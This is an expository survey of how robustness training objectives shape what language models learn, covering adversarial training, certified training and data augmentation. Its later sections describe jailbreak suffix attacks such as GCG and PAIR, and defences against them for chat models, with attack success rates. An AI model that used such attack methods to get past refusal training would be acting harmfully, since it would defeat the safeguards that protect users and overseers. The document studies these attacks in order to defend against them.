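# How different robustness training objectives shape what neural language models learn

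## Inductive bias and the ways of training for robustness

Robustness training methods aim to make a machine-learning model behave correctly when its input changes. For a model that reads text, the change may be a swapped word, a small shift in the numbers that represent a word inside the model, an inserted negation, or a new framing of the same question. Researchers build the required behavior into the training objective (the quantity that training minimizes) or into the training examples. Some requirements are that the model give the same answer across a set of altered inputs, while others are that its answer change when the meaning does. A model can meet either kind without meeting the other, and the choice between them may affect what the model learns about language. The baseline is standard training, which uses the original examples and no robustness term.

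### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples does not determine what a model should do with inputs outside it. Suppose a model learns to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and in its training set every positive review contains the word "good", no negative review does, and "not" never occurs. The rules "positive if 'good' appears" and "positive if 'good' appears and nothing negates it" both fit these data perfectly, but they give different labels to "the movie was not good".

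A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one rule. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) gives the standard definition, which Gordon and Desjardins quote. It counts as bias anything that leads a learner to prefer one rule to another, apart from how well the rules fit the training examples. The term does not imply prejudice or error, and a learner without any bias would have no grounds for any answer to a new input.

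Part of the bias comes from the architecture, the fixed plan of the network. A network that averages the vectors of the words in a sentence gives the same output for "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", because the average ignores word order, and training cannot change that. A network that reads words in sequence can represent the difference, though it may fail to use it.

Data contribute to inductive bias in two ways. Most language models are first pre-trained on a large body of general text, and this makes some later solutions easier to reach than others. The task examples also matter. If someone adds negated reviews to the training set, the rule that looks only for "good" no longer fits. By Mitchell's definition, the added reviews strictly remove a candidate rule rather than create a preference among those that remain. Relative to the original examples, however, they do create a preference,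 since two models that both fit those examples now differ on negation. An augmentation method can be said to have a bias in this sense.

The training objective is the remaining source of inductive bias. A researcher can keep the architecture, pre-training and original examples fixed and add a penalty when the model changes its answer under small perturbations. This penalty separates solutions that the original loss scored equally. Optimisation choices, such as the batch size or the random starting weights, also affect the outcome, so a difference between two models is evidence about the objective only if these choices match or their effects average out over several runs.

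### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model first splits a text into words or fragments of words, called tokens, and looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of often several hundred numbers. Successive layers then combine these vectors, and the intermediate vectors are called hidden activations. A classifier outputs a probability for each label. Its loss on an example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, which is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows large as it approaches 0.

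Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. For example, fine-tuning can turn BERT and RoBERTa, which are pre-trained to fill in hidden words, into sentiment classifiers. Developers also fine-tune chat models, which produce written replies instead of labels from a short list. In refusal training, they pair harmful requests with replies that decline them, usually alongside harmless requests with helpful replies. The task resembles classifying requests as "answer" or "refuse", though neither class has a fixed list of correct replies.

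### The min-max objective

Adversarial training trains a model on the version of each input that raises its loss most, within a permitted set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

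Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution the examples come from, $\theta$ the parameters of the network and $L$ the loss. The perturbation $\delta$ ranges over a set $S$, often all vectors of length at most some small radius $\epsilon$. If $S$ contains only the zero vector, the formula reduces to standard training.

The inner maximisation holds the network fixed and searches $S$ for the perturbation that increases the loss most. An exact search is infeasible for a neural network, so researchers follow the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input, which points in the direction of steepest increase. A single step gives $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert$. A stronger search takes many smaller steps and, whenever the perturbation leaves $S$, moves it back to the edge of the set. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021)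 uses the same formula to fine-tune BERT on perturbed embeddings, with twenty steps of one fifth of $\epsilon$ each.

The outer minimisation step holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Training alternates between the inner and outer steps because each change to $\theta$ can change which perturbations raise the loss most. Some methods train only on perturbed inputs, while others add the loss on the originals. A small worst-case loss over all of $S$ would guarantee that no permitted perturbation fools the model on the examples used to compute it. Gradient search finds a perturbation with high loss but doesn't prove that no other has a higher one, so in practice the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the search finds the worst case.

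The label $y$ stays fixed inside the maximisation, so the formula assumes that no perturbation in $S$ changes the correct answer. Whether that assumption holds depends entirely on the choice of $S$. The formula has no term that penalises a model for keeping its answer when the correct one changes.

### Why text differs from images

Slightly brightening a few pixels produces another valid image that most viewers could not tell from the original, but words are discrete and can't be changed so slightly. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) count this discreteness among the main obstacles to using vision methods in natural language processing (NLP). They add that readers can usually see a change to a text, so NLP researchers limit how much the change alters the meaning, rather than how visible it is, as vision researchers do.

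Embeddings restore a continuous space, but the words of a finite vocabulary occupy only finitely many points in it. A ball of any positive radius around the embedding of "good" contains infinitely many points, and, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) observe in *The King is Naked*, almost none of them corresponds to a word. Requiring a model to keep its answer throughout the ball therefore constrains it on inputs that no text can produce.

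Distance between embeddings is also a poor guide to a word's effect on the label. Pre-training tends to place words near each other when they occur in similar contexts, and "good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) gives this as the reason a language model may assign the two words similar vectors. Replacing "good" with "bad" then reverses the label with only a small change in the embedding. A paraphrase such as "an enjoyable thriller" preserves the label but lies far outside any word-by-word neighbourhood. Inserting "not" adds a word, so a set of substitutions that keeps the number of words fixed excludes the negated sentence.

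The same difficulty arises with images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when twenty pixels change. In text, such a reversal needs no careful construction, because replacing a word with its antonym can reverse the meaning.

### One sentence under each objective

Take the review "the movie was good", with the label positive.

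Embedding perturbation shifts the vectors for the four words together, in the direction that most raises the loss, before the model receives them. The prediction must stay positive for every shift within the radius, and the objective never requires it to change. If the radius is large enough to take the vector for "good" to the vector for "bad", the objective also requires a positive prediction for "the movie was bad". Miyato and colleagues rescale the embeddings to a standard size, since a network could otherwise make the perturbation negligible by learning very long vectors. They present the method only as regularisation, to limit overfitting, and not as a defence, because an outside attacker could not supply perturbed embeddings.

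Worst-case synonym replacement uses only real words. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses the gradient to rank words by their influence on the loss, then replaces them one at a time with near neighbours, rejecting any candidate that changes the part of speech or alters the sentence's meaning too much. The neighbours come from "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together. The search might produce "the film was nice", which joins the original in the training set with the same positive label, so the model is trained to give the same answer for both. With eight substitutes for each of four words, even a short sentence has $9^4 - 1 = 6{,}560$ altered versions, so the method searches them selectively.

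Random synonym replacement samples substitutions instead of searching for the most damaging ones. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) replace each word independently with one drawn from a list of neighbours, all equally likely, and train on the resulting sentence. "The film was nice" and "the movie was decent" both keep the positive label. As in worst-case training, the model is trained to keep its prediction when synonyms are swapped, but the objective is the average loss over the altered sentences instead of the maximum, so a rare and damaging combination has little effect. At test time, the method takes a vote over many random rewordings, and the margin of the vote can be used to derive a robustness guarantee. *Text-CRS* (2023) instead weights substitutes by similarity, on the grounds that "excellent" and "admirable" are not equally close to "good".

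Certified training aims at a guarantee that covers every permitted combination of word substitutions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes upper and lower limits through the network, to compute an upper bound $u$ on the loss under any allowed substitution. Training then minimises $(1-\kappa)L + \kappa u$, where $\kappa$ sets the weight of this bound. In the example, every combination of allowed substitutes for "movie" and "good" must leave the prediction positive. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies a similar requirement to character changes as well as synonyms. IBP encloses the substitutes' vectors in a box that also contains points between the words, so the training target is stricter than robustness to the listed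 substitutions alone. A certificate proves that no listed substitution changes a correct prediction, but it does not cover unlisted words or show that the listed substitutes are equivalent in meaning. Failure to certify does not prove that a successful attack exists, because the bound may be loose.

Latent perturbation changes the network's hidden activations and leaves the words of the review as they are. Training shifts the activations at one or more layers in whichever direction raises the loss, and the classifier must still label the review positive. In these layers, the vector at the position of "good" also carries information about neighbouring words, so the shift can represent a change in the meaning of the phrase, not only of one word. For a chat model, a developer can replace the label with a refusal. The perturbation then pushes the activations towards compliance with a harmful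 request, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

Counterfactual augmentation instead trains the model to change its prediction after a small edit. An annotator edits the review as little as possible so that its correct label flips, for instance to "the movie was bad", where only one of the four words has changed. The new sentence enters the training set as negative. Wang and colleagues require a robust model to give the new label after such an edit. From the original and edited sentences, the model can learn that the difference between the labels lies in the adjective, but it learns nothing about "film" or "nice".

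Rule-based augmentation applies one linguistic operation across many sentences. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define a rule of "shallow negation" that turns a positive movie review into negative ones such as "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". Negating "bad" instead gives a positive review. They generate sentences from templates with slots for a genre, an intensifier and an adjective, and label each template in advance. The core of what they call semantic robustness is that the label must follow the rule's effect on meaning, and the model's performance must fall no more than a small tolerance below its performance on ordinary text. Unlike an annotator's minimal edits, the generated sentences may differ from any original in length and structure.

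Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. For example, a user may ask a chat model whether "the movie was good" is a positive review, and then ask again after mentioning that she hated the film. Her opinion is irrelevant to the question, so the response should stay the same. Virtual adversarial training, an early related method that Miyato and colleagues apply to text, penalises the divergence between the model's output distributions on an input and on a perturbed copy. This comparison requires no labels, so the method can use unlabelled reviews. However, without labels, consistency training can preserve mistakes. If the model wrongly calls the review negative in the original prompt, it can satisfy the objective by giving the same wrong answer to the second.

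### Invariance and the correct response

Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction on a text $x$, and $O(x)$ the correct label, as an ideal judge would assign it. Invariance over a perturbation set requires $f(x') = f(x)$ for every altered text $x'$ in the set, while correctness requires $f(x') = O(x')$. The two requirements coincide when the model labels the original correctly and no alteration in the set changes the correct label. Otherwise they differ, and a model can satisfy invariance by giving wrong labels.

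Two kinds of error follow when a model classifies the original input correctly. An oversensitive error is a change in the prediction when the correct label stays the same, and an overinvariant error is a failure to change the prediction when the correct label changes. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call these errors fickle and obstinate, respectively. Their example is a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Both questions ask, in slightly different words, for the difference between analog and digital systems. The classifier makes an oversensitive error when "digital" is replaced with "digitized" in one question and it no longer predicts that the two are duplicates. It makes an overinvariant error when "difference" is replaced with "sameness" and it still predicts that they are.

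Neither the oversensitive nor the overinvariant error rate is very informative without the other. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything never makes an oversensitive error, and it satisfies every invariance objective on positive reviews. A classifier that changes its answer after every edit never makes an overinvariant error on a two-label task.

The labels of altered texts also need checking. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" are synonyms, yet swapping them in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning. Replacing a word with its antonym, on the other hand, can leave the label unchanged. If a speaker says that the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the statement implies that some outdoor activity is a good idea.

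An invariance objective does not by itself force a model to ignore antonyms. Suppose the permitted substitutes for "good" are "nice", "fine" and "decent". A model could learn that these four words belong together and that "bad" does not. It could also learn to give adjectives less weight and rely more on other words in the review. Both solutions keep the prediction fixed over the listed substitutes, but they treat "the movie was bad" differently. The objective does not constrain that case if the perturbation set excludes "bad", so which solution training tends to find depends on inductive bias. Counterfactual and rule-based examples also leave more than one solution open. For example, a model may learn to flip its answer whenever "not" appears and then fail on "not only good but moving".

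### What each kind of evidence can show

Under stated assumptions about the data and the perturbation set, theorists can prove what is true of every model that satisfies an objective. For example, if the set includes perturbations that change an input's correct label, every such model must make certain errors. Real training satisfies an objective only approximately and on finite data, so such a proof does not show how large the effect will be in a particular network.

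Controlled comparisons come closest to isolating the effect of the objective. The researcher trains two models with the same architecture, data and starting point, varying only the robustness term, and repeats the runs with different random seeds. How to interpret the difference depends on the control. Miyato and colleagues include a version with random noise in place of the adversarial perturbation, which separates the effect of worst-case perturbations from that of perturbations in general. Yoo and Qi compare adversarial training with other forms of augmentation that add about as many new examples, since extra data alone might account for a gain.

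Tests that pair inputs with edited versions show which decisions changed. Overall accuracy can stay the same while oversensitive errors fall and overinvariant errors rise, and only pairs with known labels reveal this shift. These tests cover only the edits someone thought to include. Without a comparison model from standard training, they also can't show whether the training objective caused the model's behaviour.

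Researchers analyze a model's internals to find the mechanism behind its behavior. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the hidden activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in its decisions. Ebrahimi and colleagues also caution that the grammar a network learns may not match linguists' categories, so they supplement their probes with measures that do not need such categories, including how much each word influences the others.

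Experiments on chat models, and on the reward models that score replies during training, test the objectives on open-ended output. A person or another model has to judge whether two responses are the same and whether a response is correct, and the judge's errors affect the results. The training methods also tend to combine a robustness term with new data and a term that protects general ability, so identifying which component caused an effect depends on experiments that remove one at a time.

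Audits of released models cover the systems people use and can document patterns such as over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). However, they are the weakest evidence about what causes these patterns. Developers combine many objectives and data sources, rarely publish their full training methods, and may place separate filters around the model, so the same pattern of refusals could arise from several kinds of training.

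## What theory says about training against bounded perturbations

The inner maximisation of adversarial training has no exact solution for most networks, but one line of algebra solves it for a linear classifier. The solution shows how the shape of the perturbation set favours some weights over others. Much of the theory extends this calculation to the path an optimiser takes, to networks with several layers, or to simplified transformers.

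### The linear case

Suppose a classifier scores an input $x$ by the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. With correct label $y$, the margin is $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose length, in some norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$, is at most $\epsilon$. This changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. The most negative value the attacker can reach is $-\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights, defined as the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all $\delta$ of length at most 1. Hence

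$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_{p^*},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1.$$

Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training on margins reduced by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_{p^*}$. This reduction acts as a regulariser, a term that favours weights with a small dual norm, and the perturbation set determines which norm that is. If the attacker may move every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights ($\ell_1$). If the attacker may move the whole input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$ ($\ell_2$), the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weights.

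Suppose a positive review has one strongly positive word and four mildly positive ones, each represented by a single number, so that $x=(1,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. Classifier A puts weight 1 on the first word and 0 on the others. Classifier C has weights $(0.5,\,0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25)$. Both have margin 1 on this review, so standard training would not favor either based on margin. Let $\epsilon=0.25$.

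With a budget for each word, the attacker can lower all five numbers by 0.25. A's absolute weights sum to 1, so its margin falls to 0.75. C's sum to 1.5, so its margin falls to 0.625. With one Euclidean budget for the sentence, the attacker has to divide the same 0.25 among the words. A still keeps 0.75, because the attacker can use all of it on the only word that A uses. C's weights have Euclidean length $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$, so C keeps about 0.82. The per-word budget therefore favours reliance on few words, while the Euclidean budget favours reliance on many. No classifier with margin 1 on this review keeps a larger margin than A under the per-word budget, or than C under the Euclidean one.

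The preference for few words also depends on the data. In the example, the per-word budget favours concentrating weight on one word because that word carries more evidence than the rest. If all five numbers were 0.5, every classifier with non-negative weights and margin 1 would have weights that sum to 2, and the per-word budget would favour none of them.

This is an illustration, not a theorem about transformers, where the effect of one word depends on the others and there is no single weight vector. For small $\epsilon$, a similar result holds locally, and the worst perturbation raises the loss by roughly $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient at that input. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to be less sensitive near each training example. The perturbation set determines how that sensitivity is measured, and the calculation doesn't use the meanings of the words.

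### The optimiser's contribution

Many weight vectors may classify every perturbed training example correctly, and the one that training reaches depends on the optimiser as well. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved a result for linear classifiers trained with the exponential loss and infinitesimal steps, on data that some classifier separates even after perturbation. Their theorem covers steepest descent, a family of optimisers in which each member measures the length of a step in its own norm $\ell_r$. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the solution to

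$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_{p^*}\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

The perturbation set determines the norm in this problem's constraint, and the optimiser determines the norm that is minimised. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) analyses gradient descent, which corresponds to $r=2$. Tsilivis and colleagues say their theorem generalises that earlier work and a similar result for standard training.

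For gradient descent and Euclidean perturbations, the two norms are the same. When $w$ has length 1, the reduced margin is the ordinary margin minus the constant $\epsilon$, so the same direction maximizes both. Under these assumptions, adversarial and standard training converge to the same classifier, and any difference between them must come from stopping training before it converges.

The two norms differ when each word has its own budget. The table applies the theorem to the five-word review as the only training example, with $\epsilon=0.25$. Coordinate descent ($r=1$) updates only the weight with the largest gradient, and sign descent ($r=\infty$) moves every weight by the same amount.

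| Optimiser and objective | Limiting weights, scaled to margin 1 | Margin left under the per-word budget |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent, standard or adversarial | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| Gradient descent, adversarial | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.65 |
| Gradient descent, standard | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.625 |
| Sign descent, standard or adversarial | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.58 |

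Under gradient descent, adversarial training moves weight towards the strongest word but stops well short of the most robust classifier. Changing the optimiser has a larger effect here than adding the attacker. The objective becomes decisive as the radius grows. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the attacker can erase the four weak words, and even gradient descent then gives them no weight.

Tsilivis and colleagues call this mismatch between optimiser and perturbation set the price of implicit bias. In their simulations with Gaussian data, different optimisers generalised about equally well under standard training, but with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, gradient descent left a larger gap between training and test robust accuracy than coordinate descent. The architecture can have a similar effect. When they wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, $u_+^2-u_-^2$, the model could express the same classifiers,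 but gradient descent on $u_+$ and $u_-$ found ones that generalised much better under attack. A likely reason is that, for any given weights, the smallest possible squared length of the new parameters equals the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a bias towards short parameter vectors becomes a bias towards using few features.

A small $\ell_1$ norm isn't always the right goal for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, however. The upper bounds that Tsilivis and colleagues derive on the robust error depend on how many features the correct rule uses and how many each input contains. Suppose both the rule and the inputs have $k$ active features out of $d$. The term that robustness adds to the bound then scales as $\epsilon k$ for a classifier with small $\ell_1$ norm and $\epsilon\sqrt{kd}$ for one with small Euclidean norm, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$. When the rule uses nearly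 all the features and each input contains only a few, the Euclidean bound is lower. A task whose label depends on a few words would be closer to the first case, though these are bounds for linear models, not measurements on text.

For deep networks, the theory mostly concerns standard training. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin, divided by the size of the parameters, keeps increasing. Training also approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends this to steepest descent in other norms, where the optimiser's norm again determines which margin grows.

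Transformers do not fully meet these conditions. They have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists residual networks among those whose implicit bias was not well understood. Developers also usually train language models with variants of Adam, which rescales each parameter's update, instead of plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews proofs that Adam maximises an $\ell_\infty$ margin, the same margin the table gives for sign descent, and notes that how examples are batched can change the result. In experiments on deep image classifiers, Tsilivis and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm mattered more for robustness as the perturbations grew.

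### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

IBP replaces the search for a damaging perturbation with arithmetic on intervals. Suppose each input to a layer lies between a lower limit and an upper limit, and write $c$ for the vector of midpoints and $r$ for the vector of half-widths. A linear layer $Wx+b$ turns these into

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Because it never reverses the order of two numbers, the new limits are the ReLU of the old lower limit and the ReLU of the old upper limit, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains. Repeating these steps gives, at the output, a lower bound on the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If all these bounds are positive, no input in the original box changes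 the prediction.

The limits are always valid, but they can be loose because IBP ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose an input lies between 0.75 and 1.25, two hidden units each copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0, but IBP computes an interval from 0.75 to 1.25 for each hidden unit and therefore an interval from $-0.5$ to 0.5 for the output.

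For two linear layers, the exact half-width of the output is $|W_2W_1|\,r$, while IBP computes $|W_2||W_1|\,r$. IBP takes absolute values before summing over paths through the hidden layer, so positive and negative paths can't cancel. The two half-widths agree for every box only if all the paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign. With 100 hidden units and weights of $+1$ or $-1$ chosen at random, the exact effect of one input on one output is typically about 8, while IBP gives 100.

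Training against the IBP bound can lower it by shrinking the weights or by aligning the signs of the paths. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that, for deep linear networks at initialisation, the IBP limits are further from the exact ones when the network is wider or deeper, and that IBP training tightens them. Its experiments found the same pattern in ReLU networks. All the IBP-based methods led to tight limits, but the other methods did not tighten them. This effect depended more on the size of the box passed through the network during training than on the set of perturbations to be certified.

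For a single linear layer, interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact and gives the $\ell_1$ penalty of the linear case. In a deeper linear network, the penalty sums the absolute values of the weight products along every path, which is at least as large as the $\ell_1$ penalty for the equivalent single layer and often much larger. Some of the effect of IBP training therefore comes from its loose bounds rather than from the requirement that predictions survive the permitted changes. For word substitutions, the size of the box around the substitutes' embeddings may affect what the model learns as much as the list of substitutes does.

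### Robust and non-robust features

A well-known account of what adversarial training does to a model comes from 2019 work on images by Tsipras, Ilyas and their colleagues, as summarised in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025). Robust features, such as an object's shape, are properties that people can interpret and that stay predictive under small perturbations. Non-robust features are faint patterns, such as details of texture, that correlate with the label, but an attacker can reverse them with an imperceptible change. Models trained the standard way use both kinds because both improve accuracy. Adversarial training makes the model rely on the robust features, which usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

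Kumano and colleagues give a simple example of this account. One feature equals the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the other $d-1$ features has the same sign as the label and a random size between 0 and $\lambda$, so its average size is $\lambda/2$. A linear classifier with weights between 0 and 1 is trained to maximise its average margin. Standard training gives every feature weight 1. With $d=20$ and $\lambda=0.1$, moving each feature by 0.0975 against the label then brings the average margin to zero. A classifier that used only the strong feature could withstand any change smaller than 1. Under adversarial training with perturbations of up to $\epsilon$ per feature, each feature adds its weight times its average size minus $\epsilon$, or $w(\lambda/2-\epsilon)$ for a weak feature, to the average margin. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, the weak features reduce the margin, so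 training sets their weights to zero.

The threshold works like the one in the five-word review. A feature is robust only relative to the perturbations allowed. The link to human perception is also weaker in text, because a word that correlates with the label by accident is as visible to a reader as one that expresses an opinion.

### Adversarial training and in-context learning

More recent theory uses in-context learning, in which a transformer infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. To make the mathematics tractable, researchers replace standard attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into proportions. The prompt is a table of numerical examples with their labels, followed by a query whose label the model must predict.

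Kumano and colleagues pre-train a one-layer linear transformer on a family of tasks that differ in which feature is the robust one. The attacker perturbs only the query, not the examples in the prompt. No single linear classifier can be robust on all these tasks, since each task needs weight on a different feature. After adversarial pre-training, however, the transformer relies on the robust features of a task it has not seen, except when non-robust features vastly outnumber robust ones. It is less accurate than a standard model on clean queries and needs more examples in the prompt to match that model's accuracy.

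Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, goes further by analyzing several layers and a Euclidean attacker. In the basis of a given task, the features multiplied by the label have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The most robust classifier has weights $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and rises with the attack radius. For example, if one feature has mean 1 and variance 1 and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04, the best weights without an attacker are 1 and 5, so the weak but very regular feature gets five times the weight of the strong one. At a radius of about 0.54, $\tau$ equals 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.19.

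Kumano proves that adversarial pre-training approaches this optimum on unseen tasks as the numbers of tasks and examples grow, if the transformer is deep enough. Standard pre-training does not reach it even with unlimited data, unless the features have a special structure, such as being independent with equal variances. In that case, the term $\tau I$ only rescales the weights, so the standard solution is already the most robust, much as it was for gradient descent with Euclidean perturbations.

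Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on image classes absent from pre-training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The pattern the theory predicts thus also appears with softmax attention, at least for images.

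### Short adversarial suffixes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Suffix attacks append a string of tokens to the request, and longer suffixes tend to work better but take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long training suffixes must be.

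In their model, a one-layer linear transformer sees $N$ examples of a linear relation and must predict the value for a query. An attacker adds $M$ further examples and moves each by at most $\epsilon$ in Euclidean length, without changing its label. Fu and colleagues analyse training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to solve. The result has the same form as the weights in Kumano's analysis: the attack adds a multiple of the identity matrix before an inversion, and this makes the learned predictor less responsive to the examples in the prompt. Under further assumptions on the radius and the suffix lengths, they bound the error under attack by

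$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The last term depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker uses a suffix four times as long, doubling the suffix length in training keeps this term the same.

The bound concerns scaling and does not guarantee accuracy. Before simplification, it contains the term $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the input covariance. A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of only $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, and no attack can change its output. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the trained transformer does better under attack than a predictor that ignores the prompt.

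Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens from the GCG attack, which uses gradients to choose tokens, and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When they also used GCG for testing, the attack success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

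The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. Any quantity that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with attack success, so the correlation does not establish the square root specifically. The correlation was also weaker for other attacks. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, two other methods for finding suffixes. Two further suffix attacks had success rates close to zero in most cases, which left little variation to explain. The theory does not cover PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. PAIR's success on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token ones.

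### Perturbed embeddings and singular values

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens by perturbing the embeddings of a harmful request. Attackers can usually enter only text, so it is not obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should help. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) adds a trainable embedding matrix $W^E$ to the one-layer linear transformer. During training, the attacker perturbs the embedded examples, each within radius $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker perturbs the last $M$ examples before they are embedded, each within radius $\rho$.

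As in the earlier analysis, Fu and Wang study an upper bound on the training loss. If the embedding has no more dimensions than the original input, the error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger training radius lowers the bound. Fu and Wang argue that this is why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. The bound is higher when a few singular values are very large or when one is very small.

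This explanation needs two qualifications. First, if all the singular values equal $s$, the fraction depends on $\epsilon$ only through $\epsilon/s$, so a model could cancel the effect of a larger radius by learning larger embeddings. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to prevent this. Second, when the matrix is fixed, the learned predictor shrinks towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows, so part of the fall in the bound comes from the model responding less to its prompt, including the informative parts. As in the suffix theorem, the constant term exceeds the error of always predicting zero, so the bound can't distinguish useful robustness from unresponsiveness.

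The singular values led to a new method, Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training (ER-CAT), which adds a penalty on their spread to the training objective. Fu and Wang compared it with continuous adversarial training (CAT) on six chat models, with a perturbation radius of 0.05 per token. They attacked each model with 100 harmful requests, making five attempts per request, and averaged the success rate. To measure usefulness, they had a judge model compare answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci003, an older model, and adjusted the results for length. The table gives percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

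| Model | GCG attack success | PAIR attack success | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
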